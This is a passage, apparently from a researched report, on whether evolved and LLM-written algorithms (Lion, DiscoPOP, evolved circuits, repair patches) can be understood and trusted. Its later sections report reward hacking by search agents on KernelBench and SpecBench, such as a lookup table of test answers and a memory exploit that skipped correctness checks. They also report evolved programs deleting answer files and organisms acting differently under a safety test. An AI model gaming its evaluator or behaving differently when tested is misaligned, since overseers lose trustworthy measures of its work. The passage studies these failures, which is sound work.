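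The search changed the 1,800 bits that determine what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. It tested every candidate on the real chip, not in a simulation. After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered. Thompson first traced the wiring and crossed out everything without a path to the output, which removed about half of the circuit. Next, Thompson used a program that held randomly chosen cells at a constant value and kept each change if the circuit still worked, much like the method Spector and Helmuth later used on software. Only 32 cells mattered, including some that had been crossed out because they had no connected path to the output. The circuit worked less well without these cells, and in one case it failed badly. Thompson suggested that they influence their neighbours through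 the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram.

The trial-and-error search could miss cells that affected the circuit. Holding constant any one of several cells in a corner of the chip made too little difference for the automatic test to detect, but holding them all constant clearly made the circuit worse. Thompson had to settle these cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Anyone who simplifies an evolved kernel by measuring its speed could have the same problem, because running times also vary between measurements and many small losses can add up.

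In later laboratory work, investigators worked out how the circuit turns a slight timing difference into a steady output, but not where that difference comes from. The circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components worked at all. Even without fully understanding the circuit, the investigators could conclude that it is very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation, because every cycle of the input forces it back into a fixed state.

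The output of ordinary software mostly doesn't depend on the physics of the chip, so a person reading a scheduling rule can see everything that determines what it will do. But the text of a tiling rule like Gemini's does not show why one tile size is faster than another or whether it would still be faster on different hardware.

### When a language model writes the edits

Language models usually write code with descriptive names, comments and familiar idioms, so a reviewer can at least see what a program is supposed to do. Their edits also target chosen parts of the code, so the theory that introns (code with no effect) protect programs from random swaps is less relevant. But there are still more long programs than short ones, and programs still grow. In one search, a placement rule grew from 45 lines to 456.

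Selection does not remove false comments from evolved code, because comments do not affect a program's score. Genetic programmers call such parts of a program introns. If an edit replaces a line of code but leaves the comment above it, the comment may no longer be true, and the evaluator will not detect this. A false comment can mislead both reviewers and the language model, which reads it when the program returns as a parent.

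A wrong comment can sound plausible. The toy scheduling rule from the first section sorts jobs by due date plus length, but suppose the language model had written the comment "run the jobs with the least slack first" above it. Slack is the spare time a job has before it must start, so at hour 0 it equals the due date minus the length. That is 18 hours for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 8 for D. A rule that followed the comment would run B, C, D, A, but the actual rule runs B, D, C, A. Both orders begin with B and end with A, so a reviewer who glanced at the output might not notice the error. The reviewer could find it in a minute by working out the full order the comment implies and comparing it with the order the code produces.

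### EvoSpeak's explanations

Xu and colleagues designed EvoSpeak to make evolved scheduling rules easier to understand. It combines genetic programming, which searches for rules, with a language model, ChatGPT 4.0. Before the search, the model receives existing rules, an explanation of their inputs and the user's priorities. It looks for patterns in the rules and writes new ones for the starting population. After the search, it translates the best rule into plain language.

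The researchers tested EvoSpeak on a simulated workshop with ten machines and 5,000 jobs. They compared it with ordinary genetic programming in six single-goal scenarios, with 30 runs per scenario. EvoSpeak's rules were significantly better in three scenarios and not significantly different in the other three. The gains were small. In one scenario, the average time jobs spent in the workshop was about 1% lower with EvoSpeak (565 versus 571), but results varied much less from run to run. The starting rules that the language model wrote tended to be longer and more complex than randomly generated ones, which seems like a drawback in a system meant to make rules readable.

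Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the underlying logic. They report no fidelity scores, but they print one long example in which ChatGPT analyses several existing rules. Readers can check parts of this analysis against the rules.

ChatGPT said one rule "optimizes routing using slack and transport times". The rule does use transport time, and a longer transport time always raises its value. But its six inputs include neither slack nor the due date, so it cannot respond to either. An engineer who believed the explanation might wrongly expect the rule to prioritize jobs that are close to their deadlines.

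ChatGPT describes another rule as one that "balances waiting time, job weight, and remaining work". Part of this rule divides twice the number of operations in the queue by the job's weight, then adds a product in which one factor is the queue length minus itself. This product is always zero because neither factor can be infinite. The explanation omits this, although knowing which parts of the rule to ignore would have helped a reviewer.

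One example with two flaws is not enough to estimate an error rate. Current models are also much stronger than ChatGPT 4.0 and would probably avoid a mistake as obvious as the one about slack. But longer programs leave more room for subtle mistakes, and a reviewer is less likely to check every claim about a long program.

### Checking comments and explanations

Researchers who study ordinary software treat false comments as a known problem. *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025) notes that language models can write richer comments than older tools, but that these may include hallucinations that are unrelated to the code or impossible to verify. It proposes drawing on reports about the software and verifying the comments before showing them to developers. This would be harder for evolved code because a newly evolved rule has no such reports.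 The search trace might serve instead, although it records which change raised the score without recording why.

A reviewer can also test an explanation by turning it into predictions. If a rule supposedly uses slack, changing only a job's slack should change its priority in at least some cases. If a comment describes a branch as a safeguard against overload, an overloaded input should trigger it. Such tests can refute an explanation but not fully confirm it, because it may still be wrong about untested inputs.

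Careful reading may not be enough to catch these errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers are bad at judging assertions written by language models and too confident in their judgments. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the program should meet, such as "the total is never negative". A computer can run an assertion and report when it fails, but it can't do this with a comment, so a false comment is probably even easier to miss.

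## What did it take to understand evolved training algorithms?

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used genetic programming to find Lion, an optimizer that Google has used in production to train a model for search advertising. They published both the raw evolved program and the cleaned-up version, so outsiders can follow every step from one to the other. Lion's six statements take a minute to read, but it took eight months for another research group to show what problem they solve.

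### The search

Each training step calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set how far the weight moves. It also pulls every weight slightly toward zero, which is called weight decay.

The search that found Lion started from a simplified AdamW and kept a population of 1,000 programs. Each program was a list of assignment statements built from about 45 mathematical functions, with no loops or conditions, and it could store no more numbers per weight than AdamW does. A mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or changed an input to an existing statement. In each cycle, the search picked two programs at random, mutated a copy of the better one and discarded the oldest program in the population.

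To limit the compute each evaluation needed, Chen and colleagues scored candidates on tiny models. One was a two-layer language model, and the other was a three-layer image classifier trained on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One evaluation took up to 20 minutes on a single chip. A search used 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only about a tenth of them had to run, because the rest duplicated programs that already had a score. The researchers also tried two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

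The real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger than these tasks, so overfitting was a serious risk. In some searches, the score kept rising while performance on a task 500 times larger fell. So the researchers tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the original. If a program beat the baseline there, they also tested it on a task 100 times larger.

### From 21 statements to six

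The winning program had 21 assignments. An automatic tool traced which statements each output depended on and found eight assignments that had no effect, including one that subtracted a variable from itself and stored the zero where no other statement read it. The tool uses the program's structure rather than test data, so its results hold for every input, unlike those of the trial-and-error methods in the previous section. The researchers made the other changes themselves.

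| Evolved program | Lion | Grounds for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight statements with no effect on the output | Removed | True for every input |
| A hyperbolic cosine, stored for the next step | Removed | The next step overwrites it |
| A limit on the gradient's size, then an arcsine | Removed | No drop in quality without them |
| Square a number, take the root, divide the number by the result | Sign function | Same result unless the number is 0 or extremely small |
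| Running average built from the constants 0.9 and 1.109 | Running average with the constant 0.99 | Roughly equal |
| Fixed learning rate and weight decay | Settings that the user chooses | Different tasks need different values |

Only the first two changes leave the program's behaviour exactly the same. The case for removing the size limit and the arcsine rests on tests, and the order of removal could have mattered. An arcsine is undefined for numbers above 1, so the size limit may have kept its input in range, and someone who deleted only the limit might have broken the program. The sign function is arguably an improvement on the evolved version, which divides zero by zero when its input is 0.

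The running average changed more than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues describe the two constants as about 0.9 and 1.1, which multiply to 0.99, but the constants in the raw program multiply to 0.998. An average with the constant 0.99 covers roughly the last 100 steps, while one with 0.998 covers about 560. The large-scale results are still valid, because the researchers obtained them with Lion, not the raw program. But the paper attributes the default of 0.99 to the search, which could lead an engineer to look for an evolutionary reason for a value that seems to have come from rounding.

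### One step of Lion

Lion stores one number per weight, the momentum m, which is a running average of past gradients. For a weight w with gradient g, each step does three things:

c = b1 · m + (1 − b1) · g

w ← w − learning rate × (sign(c) + decay × w)

m ← b2 · m + (1 − b2) · g

The defaults are b1 = 0.9 and b2 = 0.99. Suppose m is −0.1, g is 0.5 and there is no decay. Then c is −0.09 + 0.05 = −0.04, and its sign is −1. Lion subtracts the learning rate times −1, so the weight rises, although the current gradient alone would lower it. The new momentum is −0.099 + 0.005 = −0.094.

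If the gradient stayed at 0.5, the weight would keep rising for eight steps and start to fall on the ninth. With the raw program's constant of 0.998, it would rise for 44 steps.

The sign function also makes every weight move by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one number per weight instead of two. One image model needed at least 16 chips with AdamW but only eight with Lion.

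### Tests at larger scale

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with well-tuned versions of other optimizers on image classifiers, image generators and language models. The image classifier ViT-B/16 reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW. When the researchers also distorted the training images, a common way to prevent overfitting, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the gap was 0.1 points. An image generator trained with Lion matched the final quality of one trained with AdamW in less than half the steps. The largest language models, with up to 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text no better with Lion than with the usual optimizer, although they scored slightly higher on average on a set of language tasks.

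To check whether Lion needs both of its weighted averages, the researchers also tested two versions that used only one to update the weights. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.5% and 79.9%, both below the 80.1% it reached with AdamW. The drop is good evidence that the second average matters, but it doesn't explain why.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" attributes Lion's advantage to noise added by the sign function, which discourages a network from memorizing its training data. Two measurements fit this explanation, though both also fit others. The classifier trained with Lion had a higher error on its training images than the one trained with AdamW but did better on new images, and random changes to its weights harmed its performance less.

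### What the theory added

In October 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion minimises the training error while holding every weight between −1/decay and +1/decay. (The lead author, Lizhang Chen, is not the Chen of the original Lion paper.)

The limit follows from the second line of the update. The sign term moves a weight by at most the learning rate, while the decay term pulls it toward zero by the learning rate times decay times the weight. If decay is 10, the pull equals the largest possible sign term at a weight of 0.1 and is three times as large at 0.3, so a weight of 0.3 must shrink whatever the gradients are. Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained a small image network with this setting, and all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

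It was harder to prove that Lion also minimises the error once the weights are inside the limits. The error can rise for a while because momentum carries weights the wrong way, as in the example above. So the researchers needed a quantity that combines error and momentum and can only fall, called a Lyapunov function. They say they found it by working backwards "with some guesswork".

The theory showed that users of Lion were setting a hard limit on the size of every weight when they chose the weight decay, which accuracy tests had not revealed. The original paper advised them to lower the learning rate and raise the decay so that the product of the two stayed about the same as with AdamW. For ViT-B/16 with distorted images, it used a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1 with AdamW, and 0.0001 and 10 with Lion. The products are equal, but the decay alone sets Lion's limit, so this choice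 confined every weight to ±0.1. For the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, the paper used a decay of 0.01 with Lion, which allows weights of up to 100 and so probably had no limiting effect.

The theory also suggests how to choose the amount of decay. More decay brings the weights inside the limits faster, but too much excludes the best solution. In an experiment on small images, the final training error started to rise only when decay exceeded 0.56. However, the ideal value depends on the largest weight in the best unconstrained solution, which nobody knows before training.

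Lizhang Chen and colleagues also replaced Lion's sign function with related functions. The original worked best on transformers, but the trend reversed on ResNet-50. They suspect this is because the search had used transformers to score its candidates. If so, the choice of test models shaped the optimizer, which matters to anyone planning to use Lion on another type of network. Chen and colleagues could not say why a random search had found an algorithm with such an orderly theory, or whether it was a coincidence.

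Later work filled some gaps. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion can approach a solution of the ordinary, unconstrained problem at the same rate as the simplest standard method if learning rate × decay × number of steps is at most one half. With a constant learning rate, the settings for the large language model would satisfy this condition for 500,000 steps, and those for ViT-B/16 for only 500. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) reports that Sfyraki and Wang identified Lion as a special case of stochastic Frank-Wolfe, a known family of algorithms named after a method from 1956.

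Other researchers have used the theory to study and build new optimizers. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends it to Muon, a human-designed optimizer. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) treats the hidden limit as a drawback and proposes a form of weight decay that leaves the original problem unchanged. It also notes that AdamW seems to impose the same kind of limit, but that nobody has a Lyapunov function to prove that AdamW converges. In this respect, researchers understand Lion, which was evolved, better than AdamW, the standard optimizer. *LionMuon* (September 2026) alternates steps of Lion and Muon and still relies on interpreting both as solving constrained problems.

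### DiscoPOP

*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) presented DiscoPOP a year after Lion. DiscoPOP is a loss function, the formula whose value training is meant to lower. It is for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. GPT-4, itself a language model, wrote the candidates for DiscoPOP.

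The formula depends on a number ρ, which measures how far training has shifted the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. At the start ρ is 0. If the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, ρ is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The standard method, DPO, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting version. DiscoPOP mixes this with an exponential:

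loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s · exp(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−βρ/0.05))

The paper prints this formula several times, and two of the versions contain a sign error. The published code settles which one is right.

The search evaluated about 100 losses. For each one, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, and GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 questions. DiscoPOP scored 7.92 out of 10, against 7.89 for DPO, and ranked sixth among the seven new losses in the paper. Lu and colleagues chose it for its consistent results on other tasks and its unusual shape. On a separate chat benchmark, its answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO. On summarization, it was slightly worse than DPO by most measures.

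These values show the unusual shape. They follow from the two formulas when β is 0.05, the setting used in the search.

| ρ | −10 | −2.37 | 0 | 1.44 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.974 | 0.754 | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.474 |
| DiscoPOP loss | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.607 |

DPO's loss falls steadily as ρ rises and the model comes to favour the chosen answer. DiscoPOP's loss is non-convex, with a dip at ρ = −2.37 and a peak at ρ = 1.44, and it rises between them. Every pair starts in this region, where lowering the loss pushes the model toward the rejected answer. Each update affects many pairs at once, and most of them can evidently get past the peak. But the rising slope may have reduced accuracy in the original chat task, where the model trained with DiscoPOP ranked the evaluation pairs less accurately than the models trained with the three other losses.

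Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip catches pairs with unreliable labels. To test this, they trained a small model to write positive film reviews and checked where the training pairs ended up. Only 1.35% lay between the dip and the peak. A separate sentiment model scored the two reviews in these pairs 0.98 points apart on average, compared with 3.9 for all other pairs, so it was harder to say which review was better.

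This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's table seems to have two averages swapped, because as printed they imply an overall average of about 1.3, not the reported 3.9. Swapping them back resolves the mismatch, so that the 92% of pairs beyond the peak differ by 4.1 points on average and the 6% below the dip by 1.1. The pairs in the backward region are therefore barely more ambiguous than those the model ranks firmly the wrong way. Checking where DPO leaves the same pairs would have been a better test.

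### Faults in the generated losses

Reading the code revealed a fault that the search could not have detected. In five of the seven new losses, including DiscoPOP, GPT-4 had used β incorrectly, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss and not only its strength. One of the five left β out. Every evaluation used β = 0.05, so the fault did not affect any score. Lu and colleagues corrected the formulas before they tried other values, but the corrected DiscoPOP still failed at extreme values of β. At 0.01 the model mostly wrote negative reviews, and at 2.5 and above training collapsed.

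The loss with the highest search score is called Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss. Its code calculates an "adaptive quantile", with a comment explaining the step, but never uses the result. The paper's formula for this loss correctly omits the quantile, though the name still includes it. A reviewer who relied on the name and the comment would wrongly conclude that the quantile affects the loss.

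GPT-4's stated reasons for its proposals are unreliable too. In the published log, its output includes the claim that a loss with a score of 7.71 had outperformed two others, although their scores were higher, at 7.88 and 7.84. Two rounds later, a score of 7.74 is described as slightly better than the baseline's 7.89. Current models would be much less likely to make these errors, but a reviewer can easily check such claims against the recorded scores.

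### DiscoRL

DiscoRL learns a rule for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error in response to rewards. The rule is itself a neural network, so there is no short program to read. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that one version of the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on games from other benchmarks. A second version, discovered on a more varied set of environments, did even better.

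DiscoRL's creators had to study the rule's behaviour to understand it. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule makes agents predict things that matter in the near future, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent will be about its next action. These findings describe some of the information the rule uses, but they do not let an engineer work out what it will do in a new situation, whereas an engineer can use Lion's formula to calculate what happens to a weight of 0.3. Google DeepMind has released code for DiscoRL, so outsiders can repeat the measurements, but most of the rule is in the network's numerical weights.

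### More recent searches

*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of them, VAD-CFR, is a variant of a standard method that repeatedly shifts play toward the actions a player regrets not having taken. VAD-CFR adjusts the weight of older rounds according to how volatile the results are. A person can find this mechanism in the code and switch it off to see whether it matters, but showing when the algorithm could fail would take a separate analysis.

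*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) uses evolution without a language model and restricts candidates to weighted combinations of a few known operations, which makes the winner easy to describe. The winner uses the sign function, as Lion does, and drops a correction that Adam, AdamW's predecessor, applies early in training. The paper compares each of these choices with conventional practice, which explains how the optimizer differs but not why it works. It also lists Lion among the optimizers that "emerged from human insight", although Lion was itself evolved. The mistake is understandable, since the published version of Lion looks like something a person would write, and it shows how easily the origin of evolved code can be lost once someone has tidied it up.

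A different approach is to search for a loss on a task that takes little compute, then apply it to the target task. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searched for losses on simulated robots before applying them to language models, and contrasted this with DiscoPOP, whose search optimized directly for the final task. Success on both tasks would be some evidence that a loss does not depend on the quirks of one evaluator, but it would not explain how the loss works.

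### Why outsiders could do this work

An algorithm's length had the most effect on how hard it was to understand. Lion's update is only three lines of algebra, yet researchers had to guess the key quantity in their proof about it. A comparable proof may not be feasible for the much longer programs that AlphaEvolve can evolve. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable, which is fair if that means people can read it. But when Lion was published, its readers did not know that the decay setting put a hard limit on every weight.

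It also helped that the researchers printed the code, so anyone can multiply the constants in Lion's raw program or look for unused variables in the alternatives to DiscoPOP. If Google had released only the final six statements, outsiders would not know where the 0.99 came from.

The third condition, sustained outside attention, is the hardest to reproduce. Lion attracted theorists because it performed well and many people wanted to use it, and theorists were still extending the analysis in September 2026. Optimizers and model components that a company evolves for its own use will get no such attention unless the company publishes them. Its own researchers would have to analyze them, and a new search can produce a replacement in days.

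## What does a high evaluator score prove?

A high score proves that a program did well on one evaluator, with the inputs and random choices that evaluator used. It doesn't prove that the program will do well in production, which is what its owners want to know. The program may have scored well by luck, by overfitting to the cases used to select it, or by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator (reward hacking). A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

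### Lucky winners

Two training runs of the same program rarely end with the same score, because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. A number called the seed sets these random choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a language model with 300 million parameters, in which only the seeds changed. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082.

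Suppose a search tries many changes to this training program and none makes any difference. The scores will still vary, and the search will keep the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of 100 candidates looks about 2.5s better than it is. The table applies this to the 300-million-parameter model and to a noisier case, a small language model from *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) that trains for five minutes on a desktop computer. The small model's score had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte when the recipe stayed the same.

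| Useless changes tried | Expected lead of the best | 300-million-parameter model | Five-minute runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51s | 0.021 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 0.027 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 3.85s | 0.032 | 0.15 |

Trying a hundred times as many candidates adds only 1.3s to the lead that luck gives the best one, so a search of 100 already produces most of that lead. Only large improvements stand out. In the five-minute runs, halving the model's depth setting improved the score by 0.353, more than twice the lead that luck would give the best of 10,000 useless changes. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites another study, which used 693 runs of unchanged code to estimate that about one useless change in seven would pass as an improvement on one benchmark if each change were checked with a single seed.

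The remedy is to rerun the winner with seeds that the search did not use. For example, the best of 1,000 useless changes to the larger model appears to lower the loss by 0.027. If the team trains the winner and the baseline four more times each, the expected difference in their mean losses is zero, with a standard error of 0.0058 (0.0082 × √(2/4)), so a lead of 0.027 is very unlikely to appear again. The eight extra runs use less than 1% as much compute as the search.

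The team has to leave the original winning run out of the new average. If it counts that run as one of five, the useless change still appears to lead by about 0.005. Rerunning the top 20 candidates and reporting the best average also inflates the result through luck, by about 0.008 here, so the team needs another set of seeds for the final figure. Fresh seeds remove the bias, but the scores are still noisy, and a real gain of 0.003 would need about 60 runs of each program to reach two standard errors.

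Real searches mix useful and useless changes. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula that breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will keep. If v is the variance of the true differences between candidates, then on average the real share of the winner's apparent advantage is

v / (v + s²)

If the true differences had a standard deviation of 0.004, the best of 1,000 candidates would look 0.030 better than the average candidate, but only 19% of that lead, about 0.006, would be real.

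Longer training reduces the noise. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports training two models three times each on a trillion tokens. Each model's final losses differed by at most 0.064%, or about 0.001 for a loss of 2, though three runs may understate the true range. No search has the compute to train every candidate on a trillion tokens, so searches select candidates using short, noisy runs. Published error bars may not cover this noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually quoted.

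### Overfitting to the test cases

Fresh seeds change the training run but not the test cases. Hu and Tang studied what happens when a search repeatedly reuses the same cases. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small, fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

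Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, including statistical tests, but none did better over a whole run than keeping whatever scored higher. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search had never used removed the average bias, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. The experiments evolved instructions, not programs, but the step that decides what to keep is the same.

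For programs, the best precedent is automated program repair. GenProg used genetic programming to mutate a faulty program until it passed every test in a suite, and its creators reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. It also introduced Kali, a system that could only remove functionality.

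| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the evaluator. Some of its tests checked only that the patched program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. The drop from 18 to 2 is closer to overfitting, because these patches gave the right output on every test input but failed on others. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. A patch can delete a feature that no test uses and still pass, and some patches deleted security checks.

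People who read the patches did not necessarily notice the errors. In an earlier study, developers maintained a subset of GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that there is no sign any of those developers thought the patches were wrong. A patch that deletes a feature is short and easy to follow, which is another reason not to treat readability as evidence of correctness.

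Qi and colleagues then repaired the evaluator, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced no patches. The better tests rejected the bad patches, and GenProg's mutations could almost never produce a correct one.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, explain why passing the tests had been such weak evidence. They examined 16 search spaces, each the set of all patches a repair system could propose. A space typically held at most one correct patch for a bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. If one correct patch and 200 wrong ones pass, a search that returns the first one it finds will be right about 0.5% of the time, even though every patch it returns has a perfect score.

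A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence of correctness when the search tends to propose correct programs. A language model trained on human code probably proposes them much more often than random mutation does. Early evidence of this came from Prophet, a repair system that ranked candidates by their resemblance to successful human patches. It found correct patches for 14 of the bugs, while GenProg found them for 2.

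### Gains that disappear in use

Language models have not solved the problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how often a better score brings no real benefit. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each improved programs over 100 steps while seeing only a public score. The researchers then calculated a private score closer to real use.

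Forty-three tasks came from KernelBench, a collection of problems in which a model writes faster code, called kernels, for graphics chips. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that contained the kernel. Ten more tasks came from ALE-Bench, which covers problems such as scheduling and packing. Their public score used a limited set of test cases, and their private score used the full set. The public score improved and the private score did not in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones.

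The researchers use "reward hacking" for all these cases, which is broader than its usual meaning. They acknowledge that on ALE-Bench it corresponds to overfitting. On KernelBench, it could even include real improvements. If a kernel takes up 0.5% of training time and becomes 20% faster, training time falls by less than 0.1%, which ordinary timing noise can hide. The 73.8% is therefore good evidence that kernel scores overstate the benefit to a whole model, but it does not mean that three-quarters of the kernels involved cheating.

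On KernelBench, the problem grew as the search went on, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls this figure the rate of reward hacking, but the results section describes it as the gap between the share of tasks that improved publicly and the share that improved privately, which may be why it is lower than the overall rate. On either reading, the gains from later steps were less often legitimate, as in some of the Lion searches. The researchers suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate improvements.

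They also tested whether self-critique would help. At certain points, they gave the model the history of its search, asked it to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and included its answer in later prompts.

| When the model reviewed its search | Rate on KernelBench | Rate on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
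| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why a 15% chance should work so much better than 10% or 20%, so anyone who adopted it because it did well here might be selecting on noise. Reviewing every new best score makes more sense in principle and had the lowest rate on KernelBench, but it had the highest rate on ALE-Bench.

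Some evidence suggests that selecting on a score does not always lead to more hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the search rewrote the software around a research agent and selected versions by a numeric score. With later versions, the agent hacked less often on 38 kernel tests that were not used for selection. The researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

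*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) followed up the workshop study with 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. In a typical failure, a database could join two tables and group rows, but could not group by a column from the joined table. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

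### Exploiting the evaluator

Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench, but one shows how a search can throw away legitimate work. The task was to write a C compiler. One branch of the search produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another branch ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The search kept the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

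Evolutionary searches exploited evaluators long before language models wrote the edits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. When GenProg was repairing a sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another project, the evaluator limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

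In a third case, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the evaluator gave every program in the population a perfect score. An auditor who read only the winning program might have found nothing suspicious, because a different candidate had deleted the files. Running the winner again in a clean copy of the test environment would have exposed the problem.

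Evolved programs can pass a separate safety test by behaving differently during it, as happened in an experiment by Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so the system tested every mutant in isolation and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates later rose because the test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs random, but organisms evolved that did the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. Ofria finally prevented the increase by tracking replication rates along each lineage.

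The best-known recent case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for graphics chips, and Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outsiders could not confirm. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels, which was possible because outsiders had access to the code.

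Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws could distort an average. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), they ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its average speedup was 3.13x, but this fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. On some flawed tasks, the output hardly changed between random inputs, so a kernel could skip most of the computation and still pass. Individual kernels showed false speedups of 50x to 120x.

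Basic arithmetic can catch some false speedups without anyone reading the code. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel timed at less than that has not done the full calculation by the standard method on that hardware. This check would miss a kernel that skips only a little of the work.

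### Google's three gates

Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve customers builds some protection into the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides the evaluation into three gates:

1. Validation examines the code before running its main logic. It looks for syntax errors and security violations, and a candidate that fails gets an enormous negative score.
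2. Verification runs the candidate in an isolated environment and checks its answers and constraints.
3. Evaluation measures what the owners want to improve, such as speed or memory use.

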